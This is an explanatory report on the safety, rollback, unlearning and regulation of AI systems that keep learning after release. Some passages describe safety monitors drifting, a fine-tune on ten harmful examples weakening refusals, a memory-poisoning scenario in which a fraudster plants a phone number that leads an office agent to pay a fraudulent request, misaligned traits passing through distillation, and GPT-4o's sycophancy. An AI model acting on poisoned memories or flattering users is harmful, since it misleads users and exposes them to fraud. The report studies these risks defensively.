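The Initiative's most ambitious idea is to monitor the mechanisms that produce safe behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. It compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, a developer could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. The check might also reveal damage before the model's answers changed. The Initiative acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

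*RefusalGuard* provides some evidence for the idea. It describes training a model on just ten harmful examples. Internal signals associated with refusal weakened as the model became more willing to help with harmful requests.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that such signals can mislead. They measured the direction in each model's internal activity that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, then compared it with the original model's direction on a scale where 1 means identical. The scores did not distinguish the most dangerous version of Mistral from the safest. The version given ordinary training scored 0.74 and complied with about 70% of harmful requests, while the version trained on safety examples scored 0.72 and complied with 1%. The version that best preserved the original direction scored 0.98 but complied with 46.7%.

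The internal circuits behind refusals can also change. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that they did so gradually during safety training. When Guo and colleagues did not recalculate their safety directions after each stage, the score after three stages was 80.1 instead of 85.2. A developer that kept checking the same 50 features could be monitoring parts the model no longer used. For now, internal checks are best used as an additional alarm that prompts tests of behaviour.

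### Agents with months of memory

Agents with long memories are hard to test even if their weights never change. Before release, a developer can test a model on thousands of invented scenarios, but after months of work each user's copy of the agent will have its own record of people, projects and past decisions.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers giving test agents artificial memories as large as real ones, which is possible but expensive. Alex Mallen points out that it is harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect that form over months of real use. For example, an office assistant might note in March that the finance director sometimes approves urgent payments by text message. In June, a fraudster persuades it to save a new phone number for the director. In August, a text from that number asks for a payment. Neither note would look alarming if tested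 alone. An agent with 1,000 notes has 499,500 possible pairs, so testers can't try them all, and some faults will depend on three or more notes.

Developers could instead test real agents at regular intervals. They could copy the memory stores of users who agree, run agents with these copies where they can't affect anyone, and compare each agent's behaviour with and without its notes. This would show how much the notes had changed the agent, but it would take a lot of resources, and people with sensitive records may be the least likely to volunteer.

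The easiest option is to test the agent without long memories and hope that the results still hold when it has them. The Aether researchers are cautiously optimistic that this will be enough if the memories are text and something limits how far they can change the agent, though they would rely on it less than developers rely on tests today. Limiting what the agent can do would reduce how much depends on these tests. For example, if a person must approve every payment to a new account, whatever the agent's notes contain, testers have far fewer combinations of notes to worry about.

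## Reversibility: what can be undone and what cannot

Some faults will get past every test, so developers also need a way to undo an update. Restoring the old version is usually the easiest part, but it doesn't remove a person's data from the restored weights, correct notes the faulty version wrote, or change what users did on that version's advice. Developers can reliably undo a lasting change only if they have already saved clean copies and recorded where each piece of data went.

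### Four kinds of reversal

Suppose an update trained on users' reactions makes a chatbot encourage people to stop taking their medication, and the developer notices after ten days. Undoing the update could mean any of four things.

| Kind of reversal | What success means | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | The service runs the same weights as before the update | Faults and personal data already in the older weights |
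| Removing data | The model is as it would have been without a particular person's chats | The same lesson, learned from other people's chats |
| Removing a behaviour | The chatbot stops giving the bad advice | The data that taught it to give that advice |
| Undoing effects | People who stopped their medication are taking it again and are well | Harm that nobody can trace or repair |

Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. If the woman with migraines also contributed to earlier updates, the restored checkpoint still retains what it learned from her. Removing her chats wouldn't stop the bad advice if thousands of other people had rewarded it. A new line in the system prompt might stop the advice within an hour, but it wouldn't remove anything from the weights. None of these steps would undo any harm already done to a man who stopped taking his blood pressure tablets on the third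 day.

The developer should usually stop the behaviour first, because that limits the harm while slower repairs go on. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, editing the system prompt before a rollback that took about 24 hours.

### Rollback in each place

A correction that exists only in a conversation disappears when the conversation ends. The other three places need more work.

**Memory stores.** Deleting a single entry is the most precise kind of rollback because a user can do it without changing the others. It is harder to find everything that came from the entry. For example, the office assistant that saved a fraudster's phone number as the finance director's might also write a summary saying that the director now prefers to be texted at that number. Deleting the original entry leaves the summary in place. To find the summary, the developer needs a record of when the assistant wrote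 each note, which version of the model wrote it and which sources it drew on. Restoring the whole store from a backup avoids the search but loses every good note written since the backup.

**Adapters.** A deployer can restore the original weights exactly by detaching the adapter, but only if it has kept the two separate. If it merged them and discarded the original, subtracting the adapter may not restore the original exactly, because of rounding errors. Adapters trained on a newer version of the shared model may also work poorly after a developer rolls that model back, so the developer should save each adapter with the model version it was trained on.

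**Shared weights.** Restoring a complete checkpoint is reliable, but removing one update from the middle of a series is not. Let θₖ be the weights after k updates, Bₖ the next batch of data and u the adjustment that training calculates. Then

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + u(θₖ, Bₖ).

Each update depends on the current weights, and therefore on every earlier update. If update 7 was bad and the service has reached update 20, subtracting update 7 doesn't produce the model that would have existed without it. The developer has to return to checkpoint 6 and repeat updates 8 through 20, which is possible only if it kept the data for them. Even then, that data comes from users who were reacting to answers from a model that included update 7.

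To restore a service, the developer needs the system prompt, filters, settings and software that went with the old weights, as well as the old weights themselves and test results showing that the old version was sound. It also needs to know where the fault began. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that harm could come from the original training, from learning after release, or from an interaction between the two. If the fault came from the original training, every checkpoint saved since release may have it too.

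### What survives a rollback

Restoring an earlier version of a model does not remove the notes that the faulty version saved about users. OpenAI found that users' stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. A flattering chatbot might save a note that a user is a gifted investor who should trust his instincts, and the restored version could treat this as fact. Deleting every note from the affected period would be too crude, because it would also remove useful ones, such as a record of a user's penicillin allergy. It would be better to withhold doubtful notes from the restored version until the user or a separate model has checked them.

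Rolling back a model also doesn't undo its effects on users' work. If Composer writes insecure code for a day, restoring its previous checkpoint doesn't repair the programs that people have already released. The developer could label each edit with the model version that made it, so that programmers can find the affected code. If a model gives bad medical advice, the developer could contact the people who received it, but may have no way to reach those who used temporary chats. These repairs become harder as a fault spreads. At Tab's volume, a two-hour fault could affect more than 30 million requests.

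People's habits may have changed as well. A programmer who spent ten days adapting to the new version has to adapt again after a rollback. This is a reason for the developer to announce and explain the rollback, as it should any other change.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers may also have used the faulty version to train other models. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). If a student was trained on 10,000 of the chatbot's answers, restoring the chatbot's checkpoint does not change the student. The developer could remove every answer that mentions medication, but a student trained on the remaining answers could still acquire the teacher's habit.

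Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal or person, then had it continue lists of random numbers or chess moves. They filtered the results and used 10,000 of them to train a student that began as the same model, then asked the student for its favourite animal or person. In one case, the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on outputs from a teacher without the preference. Cloud and colleagues also found that misaligned behaviour could pass between models this way.

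A filter that examines one example at a time is unlikely to catch the signal. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a biased teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal may lie in small differences that add up over thousands of examples. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this by replacing a teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. Students based on small Pythia models still picked up 40% to 92% as much of the preference as before. For OLMo models the range was only 5% to 36%, so frequencies are not the whole explanation.

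Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, the most common kind of adapter. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, and it depended heavily on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so it doesn't always require an adapter. Some models may be resistant, as Ministral 8B showed almost no effect in the reproduction.

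The similarity between teacher and student matters most for rollback. When both began as the same Pythia model, 97% of Tang and colleagues' students showed a stronger preference than every student in the control group, and the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were originally trained on data in a different order, 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points. A faulty checkpoint and its replacement are closely related, so training the restored version on the faulty version's answers resembles the case in which traits passed most easily.

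Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences in small models, so they don't show how often a dangerous habit would spread through a real product. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new training tasks tested, and describes a method that blocked it without making the student model worse at its task. Until developers have tested such methods on larger models and harmful traits, they should record which model version wrote each training example and discard examples from any version they have withdrawn.

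### Exact unlearning

Suppose the woman with migraines asks the developer to remove what its model learned from her. The strictest standard is exact unlearning, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define by comparing two ways of producing a model. Let D be everyone else's data, d her data, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

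Pr[U(A(D ∪ {d}), d) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D) ∈ S].

Unlearning a person's data must produce each possible model with the same probability as training without that data. The definition uses probabilities because training is random, and two runs on the same data can produce different weights. It is stricter than differential privacy, which allows each person a small influence on the model. Setting ε and δ, the parameters that limit this influence, to zero would remove it, but then the model couldn't learn from anyone.

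Retraining from scratch without her data meets the standard, at a cost that is usually prohibitive for a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues propose a cheaper method called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the data into separate parts, called shards, with each record in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Add each shard's data in smaller slices, saving the model before each new slice.
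4. Combine the models' predictions, for example by a majority vote.

The experiments split the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each, with one model per shard. To delete a record, the developer returns the model for that record's shard to the state saved just before the record's slice, then retrains it without the record. The other 19 models were not trained on the record, so the developer retrains on at most a twentieth of the data. With S shards and R slices per shard, this speeds up one deletion by at most (R + 1)S/2 times, which is 510 times for 20 shards and 50 slices.

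The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If eight people's records are scattered at random, they fall on average in

20 × (1 − 0.95⁸) ≈ 6.7

shards, or about a third of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on a simple dataset of purchases, with a loss of less than 2 percentage points in accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of images, 39 requests gave a speed-up of only 1.36 times and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each model had learned from too little data. Starting with a model already trained on other data reduced the loss to about 2 points.

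For chat data, the developer should keep each person's messages in one shard. If 50 messages from one woman were scattered among 20 shards, removing them would mean retraining about 18 or 19 of the models. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping data that people are likely to want deleted, which for a chatbot might mean conversations about health.

SISA is hard to use with large language models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer has to choose such a method before training and can't apply it afterwards to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B. Adapters may be more practical. A deployer could divide its users into 20 groups, train one adapter for each group on top of the same unchanged model, and retrain only the affected group's adapter when somebody withdraws. But each adapter would learn from fewer people,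 and the underlying model would have to be trained without any of the users' chats.

The definition also treats everyone else's data as fixed, which may not hold when a model learns live. If the woman's chats changed the model in update 7, it may have answered other users differently, and their reactions then went into update 8. Retraining without her chats keeps those reactions, some of which might never have existed without her. One person's indirect influence is probably tiny, but if the developer had to remove a large batch of data that it should never have collected, the indirect influence left behind could be substantial.

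### Approximate unlearning and its tests

Approximate unlearning adjusts a finished model instead of retraining it. Some methods come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the result is similar to a retrained model. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers developed nearly all the methods with proofs for simpler systems, such as image classifiers. For generative models, most methods called unlearning only make unwanted outputs less likely, through further training, direct edits to the weights or filters around the model. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and think it is closer to alignment than to unlearning.

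Safety researchers often test unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks. They compare a model's score before and after they try to remove the knowledge. A large fall shows that the model no longer chooses the right answers, but the knowledge may remain, since a model trained to answer such questions badly could get the same score. In a thorough test, researchers would also ask the questions in other forms and try to restore the knowledge. They would check the model's knowledge of harmless subjects such as ordinary biology too, because unlearning often damages knowledge that nobody meant to remove.

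After knowledge has been removed from a model, a user can supply relevant information in the prompt and the model will behave as if the knowledge were still there. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning." Even complete retraining doesn't prevent it, because the model can still reason from the information in the prompt.

Later training can also bring back suppressed knowledge, as *Sleeping Secrets* found with personal details. This is a serious problem for a system that keeps learning, because each update could weaken an earlier deletion. The developer should add a test for every important deletion to its standard set and rerun these tests after each update. The tests need careful protection, since a test for a leaked phone number may have to contain the number.

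### What the law asks for

Whether removal or suppression is the right response depends on the complaint. If the developer trained on the woman's chats without permission, then of the two, only removal addresses the wrong. If she is afraid that a stranger could learn her diagnosis, removal may not be enough. Bogen and colleagues describe how a retrained model could still infer someone's health from facts in the prompt and patterns in similar people's data. A filter might suppress the answer, but the developer may then have to keep the diagnosis to recognise it.

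Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues consider the question unsettled. The law sometimes allows data to be suppressed rather than deleted. In a 2019 case about Google, the EU's highest court accepted the removal of links from search results in EU countries and did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data.

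Deciding what to remove is also difficult. Deleting everything from the woman's account would miss her sister's chats about the same illness. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem in copyright. CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's own photographs of the character. Removing every picture related to cartoon mice would prevent much legitimate work and might still not be enough.

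Bogen and colleagues therefore want policymakers to treat unlearning as one imperfect tool and to judge whether a developer has made a reasonable effort. That is sensible as long as developers are precise about what they have done. A developer should say "We have removed your data" only if the current model never trained on it. If it has only added a filter and left the data out of future training, it should tell the user that.

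### Orders to delete models

US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete whole models. In *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (2025), a review for Jotwell, legal scholar Margot Kaminski traces this remedy to a 2019 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order against Cambridge Analytica.

The best-known early case concerned Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to use face recognition only if users switched it on, but had activated it automatically for most of them. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It approved the final order on 6 May 2021 (Singer and Goodyear, *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*).

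The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy all models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. The company had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement. It could keep material it was legally required to preserve, but had to identify the material and the requirement, then confirm deletion within 30 days of the requirement ending. This exception is a practical way to handle conflicts between deletion and litigation, such as the one over ChatGPT's logs. Jotwell lists later deletion orders against Weight Watchers (2022), Ring and Edmodo (2023), and Rite Aid and Avast (2024).

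The words "in part" would have severe consequences for a model that learns continuously. If a developer used improperly obtained chats in update 300, that version and every later one built on it would be based in part on those chats. A developer that had reached update 1,750 would have to discard 1,451 versions, but could return to version 299 if it had saved a copy. If it had saved no clean version, it would have to start again.

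The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend, whose article Kaminski reviews, calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and thinks it can be disproportionate, since a small amount of unlawful data may have contributed very little to a large model. He would weigh how much of the model's value came from that data, the company's culpability and the alternatives. Kaminski objects that this value would be hard to calculate, and that one of the main advantages of deletion is avoiding such calculations. Both arguments have merit. Deletion was easy to justify for Everalbum, whose face recognition depended on users' photos. For a general-purpose model, requiring the company to return to the last checkpoint from before the unlawful data was used would often be fairer than requiring it to destroy everything.

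Christina Lee, whose article Kaminski also reviews, distinguishes deleting a model because the company obtained the data unlawfully from deleting it because it is dangerous to use. She compares deleting a dangerous model to a product recall, which can begin with warnings and repairs. She also warns that deletion can hurt innocent businesses that built on the model while barely affecting the company responsible.

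The FTC now appears less willing to order deletion. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid, which had allegedly given nearly three million users' photos to another company in breach of its privacy policy. The settlement prohibits OkCupid from misrepresenting its practices but doesn't require anyone to delete data or models.

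Clarifai, the company that received the photos, nevertheless told the FTC in April that it had deleted them, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody knows whether derived models survive elsewhere. Clarifai received the photos in 2014, so other companies had years to build on its models.

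### When a rollback restores deleted data

Returning to an old version can also undo a deletion. Suppose a user deletes a note from a memory store on Tuesday, and on Wednesday a fault forces the developer to restore Monday's backup. The note comes back. This is fairly easy to prevent in a memory store if the developer keeps a separate list of deleted notes' ID numbers and removes those notes from the backup before anyone uses it. The list doesn't need to contain the notes' text, but it should also include the ID numbers of any summaries based on them.

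Weights are harder because the developer can't remove an entry from them. Consider four versions of a chatbot:

- Version A, from March, never trained on the woman's chats.
- Version B, from April, did.
- Version C, from May, followed her deletion request. The developer made it by retraining from A without her chats.
- Version D, from June, gives dangerous medical advice, and investigators find that the fault began in C.

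The newest sound version is B, but restoring it would bring back what the model learned from her. Restoring version A would honor her request, but A is older and may lack important fixes. The developer could train a new version from A without her data or the cause of the fault, but this would take time, and the new version would need full testing because it would differ from the one testers approved. With a rollback, the developer already knows how the old version behaves, and retraining gives up that advantage.

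The developer should normally choose A. If A is dangerous, the developer could run B for a short, fixed period, with a filter that blocks the woman's details, while it trains and tests a clean replacement. Her request should also have led the developer to decide in May what to do with B, so that nobody had to decide during an emergency.

A rule that excluded every checkpoint containing deleted data would be unworkable for a large service. If a million people contributed to a checkpoint and one in 10,000 of them asked for deletion each day, there would be 100 requests a day, and the checkpoint would become unusable almost immediately. The developer could instead destroy each old checkpoint after 30 days and tell users about this schedule before they agree to training. It could also train with a strong per-user privacy guarantee, although this would not satisfy a law that required complete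 removal.

Developers need to keep some older versions for longer, to measure drift and find where a fault began. The safest one to keep is the first tested version, if it never trained on users' chats. Developers can always compare later versions with it or return to it, and no request to delete a user's chats will affect it. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its retired models is a harder case, because those weights may retain details from people who later asked for deletion. Keeping the weights offline greatly reduces the risk of a leak, but Anthropic would need to check again what an old model can reveal before bringing it back into service.

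## Approving future changes in advance

When a developer retrains a system to remove someone's data or fix a fault, nobody outside the company has checked the new version. If the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, the developer may need permission to release each new version. Patients might have to keep using a faulty version while a regulator reviews the fix.

Some regulators now approve changes before anyone makes them. The developer describes a range of future changes and the tests each must pass. A change within that range that passes its tests needs no new approval. This works well for a product with one clear purpose and a measurable standard of success. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, though developers could use it for particular kinds of update.

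### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a significant change.

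A predetermined change control plan avoids some of these repeat applications. It is a document, approved along with a product, that lists permitted future changes and how the manufacturer will test each one. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It recommends the same three-part plan as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency had published the previous December. The 2024 edition describes the parts as follows:

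1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, with the performance the manufacturer expects from each. It also gives the expected frequency of updates.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and what all of them would do together.

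A plan can cover better accuracy, new sources of the same kind of data (such as another make of scanner), or better performance for a particular group of patients. It cannot change the device's intended use. The manufacturer should keep its test data away from the people developing the model, and compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version misses its pass mark and the manufacturer can't fix it, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change.

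The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider whether users can opt out of an update, whether there are criteria for a rollback, and, if past patients' data can be rerun through the new version, whether those patients will be told about any medically important differences in their results. These questions are not fixed requirements, but few chatbot developers answer all three for their users.

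Plans are optional, and most manufacturers don't seem to use them yet. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June. The records for 12 of them mentioned a plan.

### An alarm in intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care. It reads signals such as blood pressure and heart activity and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan permits this if the false alarm rate falls significantly and the sensitivity (here, the share of unstable episodes the software detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

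The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose that the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points, so the new version has to stay above 87%. The retrained model detects 89% of the n episodes in the test. An approximate 95% range for its true sensitivity is

0.89 ± 1.96 √(0.89 × 0.11 / n).

With 400 episodes, the range is 85.9% to 92.1%, so the update fails because the manufacturer can't rule out a sensitivity below 87%. With 2,000 episodes, the range is 87.6% to 90.4%, and the update passes if false alarms have also fallen. A manufacturer with too little test data therefore can't use its plan, even if the new version is good enough. Measuring the margin from the original device guards against bio-creep.

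In a second version of the example, retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability but needs a new application to do so, because the plan included no methods for testing predictions.

The FDA considers it a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan, even if the change itself is on the approved list. For example, if a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, it must apply again. Releasing a device that deviates from its plan can be illegal, and the FDA may seize the product or seek a court order. A manufacturer may skip a planned change or submit an ordinary application for it.

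This strictness makes sense because the regulator relied on the test when it approved the change. If the manufacturer could choose an easier standard after seeing the results, the approval would mean very little.

At least one device has followed this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

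### Automatic and local updates

The FDA lets manufacturers propose updates that software makes automatically, without a person reviewing each one. It recognises that these updates are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what the software may change and discuss the plan with the agency early.

Manufacturers can also propose updates that differ between hospitals or patients. The plan should explain which local conditions justify a change. In another version of the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies. Each hospital's labelling has to describe the version installed there. Local versions may suit patients better, but the manufacturer has more versions to monitor.

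In November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not yet authorised any device that adapts continuously, according to Healthcare Dive. The FDA does not appear to have updated that statement, so the position since then is less certain. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes AI devices on the market as "generally locked after authorization". That description allows for exceptions, but it suggests that manufacturers mainly use plans to replace one fixed version with another, much as Cursor does with Composer, though far less often.

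A plan for automatic updates would need exact rules for accepting or rejecting a new version. Afdideh and colleagues built a program that applies such rules and tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After each round of retraining, the program approves the new version, approves it with conditions, refers it to clinicians or rejects it. In one round, the new version's sensitivity was 70.2%, above the fixed minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the first version's 72.3%. The program allowed a fall of only 1.5 points, so it referred the new version to clinicians.

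The program also evaluates the version already in use and sounds an alarm if that version may be unsafe. In one round, it approved the new version and sounded the alarm about the old one. In another, it rejected the new version and sounded the alarm about the old one, which would leave a hospital with no safe version to run. A plan should therefore cover what happens when both the update and the current version fail, such as switching the software off and having staff take over.

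Afdideh and colleagues designed many of these rounds to produce a particular decision, so those rounds show that the rules work as intended, not that the rules would catch real faults. A more realistic test used patient data from two hospitals. The program flagged every batch of at least 500 patients from the second hospital as different, with no false alarms on batches from the first. However, it checks only whether the patients' data has changed, so it would miss a change in how the same symptoms relate to the illness.

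Regulators can't rely on accident reports to reveal a gradual decline in a device's performance, so the manufacturer has to look for it. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports about AI and machine learning devices, which found that the FDA's system for reporting harmful events can't record such a decline because it doesn't count as an event.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. These include AI used in areas such as hiring and education, and in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

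Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system reaches the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment. The change must also either affect whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. Under Article 43(4) and Recital 128, a substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented are not substantial modifications.

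Even when learning is planned, Article 15(4) also requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs shape the data it later learns from. For instance, if a hiring tool ranks older applicants too low, few of them will be hired, and the tool will get little evidence that they would have done well.

The EU rule is binding law and the FDA's guidance is not, but the guidance explains much more fully what a plan should contain. Afdideh and colleagues say that no EU law yet creates an equivalent procedure. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add such plans to the EU's rules for medical devices. It also points out their main limitation. A manufacturer can include only changes it can predict when it applies, but innovative systems often change in ways nobody predicted.

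An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This gives regulators time to explain which updates are routine and which are substantial modifications.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) tries to draw that line with hypothetical cases. CERRE is a research centre on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Both companies supported or advised the paper's series, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents.

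### Retraining a hiring tool

In CERRE's first case, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the first assessment did not cover these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. Because the retailer made the changes, it would become the provider of the modified tool and take on the provider's duties.

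CERRE then considers four smaller changes but does not settle their status. The last column of the table shows how a regulator could treat each one.

| Change | Why it matters | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | Nobody may have tested it on applicants for senior posts | New assessment, unless the first one covered those jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Results may shift between groups of applicants | Approve in advance, with limits for each group |
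| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist, though the code is the same | Allow within the range the vendor tested |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Accuracy may change significantly | Full retest, and a new assessment if the change was unplanned |

Retraining is the hardest of these to judge, because overall results can improve while one group does worse. Suppose the original tool shortlists 60% of qualified applicants in each of two groups, one of 800 people and the other of 200. After retraining, it shortlists 66% of the larger group and 45% of the smaller. The overall rate is

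(528 + 90) / 1,000 = 61.8%,

which looks like a slight improvement. A plan that set a limit only on the overall rate would let this update through. One that allowed a fall of no more than 2 points in either group would stop it.

CERRE points out that a provider can choose how broadly to define its first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but lets the provider and its customers make more changes without another one. If it is too broad, it stops being a real check. An entry such as "the tool may be retrained to improve its recommendations" would cover almost any change. The FDA's advice to list a few specific changes, each tied to its own test, is a good safeguard against this.

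Even testing an update can raise legal questions. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE thinks it is unclear whether an A/B test inside an existing service is research on the new version or a release of it. The Act has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, which requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor that secretly tried a new ranking model on half of a retailer's applicants could not use this procedure, because the applicants would not have given informed consent.

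### One hospital, four systems

CERRE's second case shows how an approved update can cause trouble in systems that nobody has changed. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients after surgery and warns staff if they get worse. It sounds the alarm sooner for patients in A's high-risk class.
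- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's warnings.

A's vendor retrains it on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update is probably not a substantial modification, because it follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, but B and C were designed around A's old scores.

Suppose the high-risk class starts at 10%. The old version of A gave a 78-year-old man a risk of 12%, and the new version gives him 8%, which is closer to the truth. He is no longer in the high-risk class, so C waits for a larger change in his vital signs before it warns anyone. The more accurate score could make his care worse, because nurses might reach him too late if C's vendor tuned its alarms to A's old, exaggerated scores, and D might offer his bed to someone else.

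Nobody in this case has clearly broken a rule, and CERRE leaves open how the parties should share responsibility. Each vendor can test its own system, but only the hospital can see how all four work together. A sensible arrangement would be for A's vendor to warn the hospital before the update and supply the old and new scores for a sample of past patients. The hospital could then run those patients' records through the whole chain and compare the results. It could delay the update until the vendors of B and C had adjusted their thresholds.

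An update can meet every commitment about a product's accuracy and still disrupt other systems that rely on its output. The FDA's guidance partly addresses this problem by having manufacturers consider whether they need to test a device alongside other equipment that its output affects. Change control plans should also name the systems known to rely on the product's output.

### Systems without a single purpose

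All of these rules are harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The intensive care alarm has one task, so its manufacturer can measure each new version against the old one, but people use a chatbot for tasks as different as writing essays, discussing their health and planning holidays. A chatbot has also usually had no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline for measuring changes.

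EU law can still treat a particular use as high-risk. If a company builds a recruiting tool on a general chatbot, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes nothing in the underlying model. It is less clear what happens when personnel staff ask their ordinary office chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. An agent given a broad task such as "sort out my inbox" might also start ranking job applicants without anyone deciding to use it for hiring. CERRE says the present rule, which depends on someone changing the system's purpose, is not well suited to this.

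The FDA faces a related problem with medical products built on generative AI, which produces new text or images, and published a discussion paper on them in August (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency notes that changes to the model, prompts, safeguards or sources of information can all change such a product, and that its intended use is harder to confine. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that many products rely on another company's model, which that company may update after the product is on sale. A manufacturer could delay such updates by pinning a model version, but only until the supplier retired that version.

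The FDA is considering whether to assess these products somewhat as medical authorities assess doctors, by checking their competence before they practise. It may also accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would suit a system with many uses, since no list of tests could cover them all, but patients would encounter some faults before the regulator did. The FDA is seeking comments on the paper, which imposes no new requirements.

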